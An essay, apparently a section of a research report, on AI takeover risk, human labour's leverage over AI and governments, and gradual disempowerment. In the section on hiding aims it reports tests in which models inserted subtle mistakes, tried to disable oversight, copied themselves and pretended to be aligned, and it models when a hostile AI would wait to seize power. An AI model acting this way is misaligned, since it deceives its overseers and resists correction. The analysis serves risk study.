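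Suppose a small error makes one machine devote slightly more of its output to copying itself. If buyers could read its software perfectly, they would pay less for it, and firms would stop using such machines. But if buyers can judge a machine only by imperfect signs of its performance, they will often miss a small error. Ely and Szentes prove that for small enough errors, the advantage in copying outweighs the penalty from lower prices. In the only stable outcome, machines produce only machines and people consume nothing.

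This might begin slowly. For example, if one machine in a million had the error, and machines with it multiplied 1% faster in each generation, they would take nearly 1,400 generations to become as common as the others. People would have time to notice and intervene, and Ely and Szentes's model leaves out governments that could do so. The result is therefore a weak forecast of human starvation, but a good reason not to rely on ownership and market prices alone. It also differs from the argument about incentives, because no machine in the model decides to stop cooperating.

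### AIs that care about people

All the reasons to cooperate given so far depend on people being useful or dangerous to the AI, or on other AIs restraining it. An AI that cared about people would also see harm to them as bad in itself, and that reason would not weaken as robots improved.

Even a little concern for people might be enough to keep them alive, because a very rich AI would need only a small share of its resources to do so. If leaving people enough to live on took 1% of those resources, the AI would do it as long as it valued their survival more than whatever it could achieve with that last 1%. However, an AI might care about something that only resembled human welfare, such as approval from its users. It might also take over because it thought it could look after people better than they look after themselves. Concern for people is therefore a stronger safeguard against extinction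 than against people losing control.

Patel says one of the main disagreements in the November debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo was how well AIs would treat people once AIs were far more numerous and capable. They also disagreed about how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Kokotajlo expects misaligned AIs to be in charge within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially, although he doesn't think everyone is likely to be dead by then. Erdil doesn't expect AI to kill everyone within the next few years, partly because he thinks extreme superintelligence is unlikely to arrive so soon.

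The good behaviour of current AIs is evidence that later ones would cooperate, since training could have produced something much worse. But people can still switch current AIs off, so their behaviour may not show how an AI would act once that was no longer possible. Even an AI that sincerely cared about people might be replaced by a successor with different training.

### Takeover before self-sufficiency

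Self-sufficiency has to come before human extinction but not before a takeover, as Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence.

In an interview, Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as putting the risk of losing control in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. Cotra's median date for self-sufficient AI is early 2036. If Christiano and Cotra are both roughly right, AIs might be able to seize power years before they could survive without human workers.

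How far dependence protects people in those years depends on what the AI does to them.

| What the AI does | Labour lost before self-sufficiency |
|---|---|
| Kills everyone | All of it, so the AI eventually stops too |
| Kills everyone except the workers it needs | Little, if it can identify them and keep them working |
| Rules openly and forces people to work | Depends on strikes, sabotage and poor work |
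| Gains control secretly and keeps paying wages | Almost none |

An AI's dependence on human labour strongly protects people against extinction, at least if the AI wants to keep running and understands what it needs. It protects them much less against losing power, and it gives the AI no reason to look after people whose work it doesn't need. But as long as chip factories need millions of suppliers, farmers and doctors, an AI would find it hard to separate those people from everyone else.

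Forced labour also has limits, because a technician who hates the new ruler could ruin a batch of chips and make it look like an accident. In the interview with Cotra and Lee, Lee hopes that people would refuse to work under an AI's constant direction through cameras and earpieces. But such a system would weaken workers' bargaining position even before robots replaced them, because the AI could hire almost anybody to take a striker's place.

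Cotra warns that if an AI needed only a small human workforce, it could rely on people it had coerced or who had willingly changed sides. If it needed ten million people, about one in every 800 people in the world would have to help it, but if it needed 8,000, one in a million would be enough. Finding one willing helper in a million would probably be much easier, though the helpers would also need to be in the right places.

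Human workers can also resist an AI that stops cooperating. People who run a power station can turn it off, so depending on them lowers the AI's chance of success and makes failure worse for it. Replacing those workers with robots removes this safeguard, even if thousands of people are still mining quartz elsewhere. Governments that want to preserve human control should therefore consider which jobs people keep as well as how many.

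### Whether an AI would hide its aims

If an AI expected its position to improve, it might behave well until it no longer needed people. AIs already have some of the abilities this would take. Salib and Goldstein describe tests in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that developers would replace them with systems that had different goals. The models put subtle mistakes into their answers and tried to disable oversight and copy themselves to other servers. In another study, Anthropic trained a version of Claude to be misaligned, and it reasoned that it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed its evaluations. Researchers set up these conflicts on purpose, so the tests are better evidence that models can deceive than that they tend to.

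Waiting would also be risky for the AI, because its owner might discover its aims or replace it. For the AI that expects early replacement, cooperation and failure both matter little (*C* and *D* are 5). An attempted takeover with a 50% chance of success is worth 17.5 to it while it needs human labour and 47.5 once it doesn't. If self-sufficiency is five years away, and being caught or replaced before then leaves it with nothing, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of either is below about 18% a year.

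Companies replace their models so often that few present systems could expect to last until human labour is unnecessary. An AI with hostile aims might therefore act early, when it is more likely to fail, or never act. It would have more reason to wait if it expected its successors to share its goals, or if it could influence their training. Companies that use AIs to train new AIs should check for such influence in particular.

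An AI's good behaviour while it still needs people is weak evidence that it will cooperate later if hostile AIs would wait until they were self-sufficient to act. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that an AI is hostile. If a hostile AI would have a 95% chance of behaving well until then, seeing good behaviour lowers their estimate only to about 19%. If half of all hostile AIs would act too early, it lowers the estimate to about 11%. Researchers can learn more by putting an AI in simulated situations where it seems to have its own robots, power and chips, and comparing its behaviour there with its behaviour when it needs people. The comparison is informative only if the AI believes the simulation is real.

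## Judging whether governments and companies would still need people

Even if AI always obeyed its owners, full automation could leave most people with little power. Governments and companies treat people well partly because they need human labour. If machines could do that work, the people in charge would lose a reason to cooperate with everyone else, much as a self-sufficient AI would.

### How being needed gives people leverage

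Governments need citizens to pay taxes, do most of the work and serve in the army and police, so citizens can bargain by refusing. Suppose a rail strike costs a government $50 million a day and meeting the strikers' demands would cost $200 million. If the government expects the strike to last more than four days, it saves money by giving in. Once machines can run the trains, the strike costs the government nothing.

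*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the pressure on governments from needing people may matter even more than elections. It argues that states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Dictators need people too, since soldiers can stand aside during a coup or refuse to fire on a crowd.

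Changes in weapons have shifted this balance before. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, explain that bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power became less concentrated. Automated weapons could concentrate it again. Binder expects that a small country with automated industry could have far more firepower than a much more populous one without it. He compares people to horses, which farms and armies stopped needing once they had engines.

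Employees have similar leverage over companies. Drago and Laine point out that Silicon Valley firms have given employees free gourmet meals and even done their laundry, because those employees could easily leave for a competitor.

People could lose this leverage before machines can do everything. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) describes an imaginary economy that needs somebody to switch on the machines every morning. Human labour is still essential, but almost anyone can do the job, so it may pay less than a person needs to live on. A government that needed only a few thousand such people could pay them well for their loyalty and ignore everyone else.

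### How people could lose power without a takeover

Drago and Laine use the term *intelligence curse* for what happens when powerful organisations earn their money from AI and lose their incentive to invest in people. To the objection that parents will always want human teachers, they reply that parents may well want them, but the state would have less reason to pay for schools because it would no longer profit from educating future workers.

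They also expect competition to discourage countries from taxing AI to support their citizens, because doing so could leave them behind their rivals. How far behind depends on how much they pay out. If industry can grow at 80% a year when a country reinvests everything, a country that diverts a tenth of that investment to households grows at 72%. After five years, its output would be about 20% lower than that of a rival that reinvested everything. A government at risk of war might find that unacceptable, but one with reliable allies might not.

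Kulveit and colleagues use the term *gradual disempowerment* for a wider process that no person or AI has to plan. Companies hand decisions to AI because competitors that do so are faster and cheaper, and governments do the same to keep up with other governments. Companies that profit from automation can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in its favour.

In the milder version, people get richer but lose influence. If household income tripled while the economy grew a hundredfold, households' share of spending would fall to 3% of what it had been, and companies would design few products for them. In the more extreme version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many people can no longer afford necessities.

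*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats disempowerment as inevitable. If progress stopped while governments still needed millions of electricians and soldiers, those people would keep much of their leverage.

A more general objection is that governments also act out of habit, law and conviction, so they wouldn't necessarily stop helping people if they lost an incentive to do so. Drago and Laine accept this but think incentives outweigh these motives in the long run. Their main evidence comes from *rentier states*, which get their revenue largely from natural resources instead of taxes on their citizens.

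### What oil has done to governments

Most research supports the claim that oil helps autocrats stay in power. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that between 1960 and 2008, no authoritarian country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. Ross also cites an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

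Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the best-known dissent, argues that oil-rich countries may be autocratic for other reasons, such as their earlier history. Using data from 1800 to 2006, it finds no resource curse after accounting for lasting differences between countries. Ross replies that oil's effect on autocracy appeared only after the 1970s, which would mean that most of the period studied came before the effect existed.

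The timing makes sense, because most oil-exporting governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s and began to collect much more of the money. Evidence from countries where oil production declined also fits. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of nine percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak and pro-democracy protests increased, as one would expect if rulers had been using oil money to buy support. Another cause is possible, but it would have to explain why the scores began to rise just as production began to fall.

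Oil seems to do much less harm to established democracies. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compares 12 countries with weighted averages of similar countries without the same oil boom. In the years after oil discoveries peaked, the 12 countries were on average 8% less democratic than those averages. But India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic, showed no significant change. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) likewise finds that Guyana's recent oil discoveries have not transformed its politics in the way the resource curse predicts.

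Brazil provides a cleaner test, because a legal formula divides offshore oil royalties among municipalities and local politicians can't influence how much they get. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) studied about 950 municipalities and found that the money helped incumbents win re-election, particularly where institutions were weak. Those incumbents hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns. The study covers only local politics in one country, but it shows that a windfall can affect elections even in a national democracy.

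Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and an active press. Its oil fund now holds over $300,000 per citizen. At a 4% return, the fund could pay each citizen $12,000 a year without shrinking.

Rulers sometimes share oil money for reasons other than good institutions. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this threat would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

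Oil states also still need people for many things that a fully automated state could do without.

| What the government needs | Oil state | Fully automated state |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Largely from oil | From AI companies |
| Workers | Still needs them, even to extract the oil | Machines |
| Soldiers and police | People, who can refuse orders | Machines, which obey whoever controls them |
| Officials and judges | People, who can use their own judgement | AI systems |

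Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate", but citizens could end up with less leverage than they have in today's petrostates. Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, so its government still depends on taxpayers and workers. Norway's success is good evidence that democratic institutions can manage a windfall, but no democracy has yet had to survive when it didn't need its citizens' work.

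Drago and Laine suggest watching how much of a state's revenue comes from companies rather than people. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. A rising share would be a useful early sign that the state depends less on its people, but a poor guide to how they will fare. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, close to Norway's share from oil, but most Congolese live in extreme poverty.

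### Who would buy the goods

Somebody or something must buy everything the economy sells, but the buyer need not be human, and human buyers need not earn their money from wages. Korinek and Juelfs call it a fallacy to argue, as people often do, that companies would have to keep people in work or support payments to them because companies always need customers.

The rows below show where output could go, ignoring foreign trade and other government spending. The first row roughly matches the United States today, where labour earns about 60% of income and consumers buy about 70% of output.

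| Situation | Total output | Bought by workers or people on benefits | Consumed by owners | Invested in machines and buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Automated, owners reinvest | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 900 |
| Automated, owners live lavishly | 1,000 | 0 | 700 | 300 |
| Automated, a 30% tax pays for benefits | 1,000 | 300 | 100 | 600 |
| Automated, AI companies keep everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

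In every row, someone buys all the output, because whoever receives the income can spend it. Commenters on cousin_it's post about an economy without human customers make the same point. One expects robots to build yachts for billionaires, and another replies that robots could just as well build them for other robots.

The objection is more reasonable for the transition. If wages fell before owners had found enough to invest in, shops and factories that serve ordinary households would close, and output might drop for a while. Korinek and Juelfs expect the economy to retool, for example by replacing farms with data centres. Governments might support household spending during such a slump, but the need for support would end once the economy had adapted.

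Companies would not profit from paying people to be their customers. If a company gives people $100 to buy goods that cost it $60 to make, it gets the $100 back but has lost the $60 it spent making the goods. People might still receive a basic income because voters demand it or owners are generous.

### Living from capital and transfers

The most optimistic answer is that people won't need wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse and living standards soar. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They compare the end of work to the end of child labour, which became unnecessary as machines made families richer.

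Barnett and colleagues expect most people to live on investments and government payments. Many families already own a home or a pension, and these could become far more valuable. If $50,000 of shares rose tenfold and then paid 5% annually, the owner would receive $25,000 a year. They also calculate that if US output and tax revenue rose tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year.

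The main evidence Barnett and colleagues give that governments would share the wealth is that governments already do. Public social spending in developed countries has risen from single-digit percentages of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35%. Barnett and colleagues argue that if rich people controlled politics, progressive taxes would have been abolished long ago.

The rise in social spending is evidence against the bleakest forecasts, particularly because much of the money goes to retired and disabled people, who do little paid work. But spending rose during a century in which governments needed workers and soldiers more than ever. Pensions also reward current workers, who expect to receive them later. The trend therefore can't show what governments would do if they needed nobody's labour.

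The optimistic case also depends on property, taxes and voting continuing to protect people. Shares are valuable only if courts enforce the owner's rights and the company doesn't lose its business to AI firms that the owner has no stake in. Tax revenue would rise in proportion to output only if governments changed what they tax. US payroll taxes, for example, pay for most of Social Security and would shrink with wages. Korinek and Juelfs suggest taxing things whose supply can't shrink when they are taxed, such as land.

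Barnett and colleagues cite Qatar, where citizens make up about 6% of the workforce and receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. They expect all of humanity to live like those citizens, with machines in place of the migrant workers. Qatar shows that a small group can live very well on other people's labour, but it was never a democracy in the decades Ross covers, and most of its workers can't receive the same benefits because they aren't citizens. People in countries without valuable AI companies could be in a similar position, since the governments taxing those companies would owe them nothing.

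### People with nothing to trade

Someone who loses everything today can usually still find work, because even a selfish employer gains by hiring them. Korinek and Juelfs express the condition for survival as

*w* + *T* ≥ *c*

where *w* is the most a person could earn by working, *T* is income from all other sources, and *c* is the cost of staying alive. If *c* is $10,000 a year, a person who could earn $30,000 survives with no other income. If automation cuts *w* to $1,000, the same person needs $9,000 from savings, relatives, charity or the state. A tenfold rise in share prices doesn't help somebody who owns no shares, and such a person has nothing else to sell.

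Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people without capital might starve, but think the risk is quite small for citizens of rich democracies. Preventing this would cost little, since giving eight billion people $1,000 a year would take $8 trillion, less than 1% of a world economy ten times as large as today's. Korinek and Juelfs favour a basic income with no work requirement, because forcing people into jobs that produce almost nothing would waste their time.

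Payments from the state would solve the income problem but could worsen people's loss of power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government funded by taxes depends on its citizens, and that this dependence reverses when citizens live on benefits. The government could then threaten to cut off its critics, who would have no wages to fall back on. Spreading ownership of AI companies widely would reduce this danger because people's incomes would not depend on a yearly budget, although a government could still seize their shares.

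Voters could remove a government that did so, but only if it left office when it lost. Today, a leader who wants to ignore an election needs thousands of soldiers and police officers to go along, and some of them may refuse. If machines did their jobs and obeyed only the leader, nobody would be in a position to refuse.
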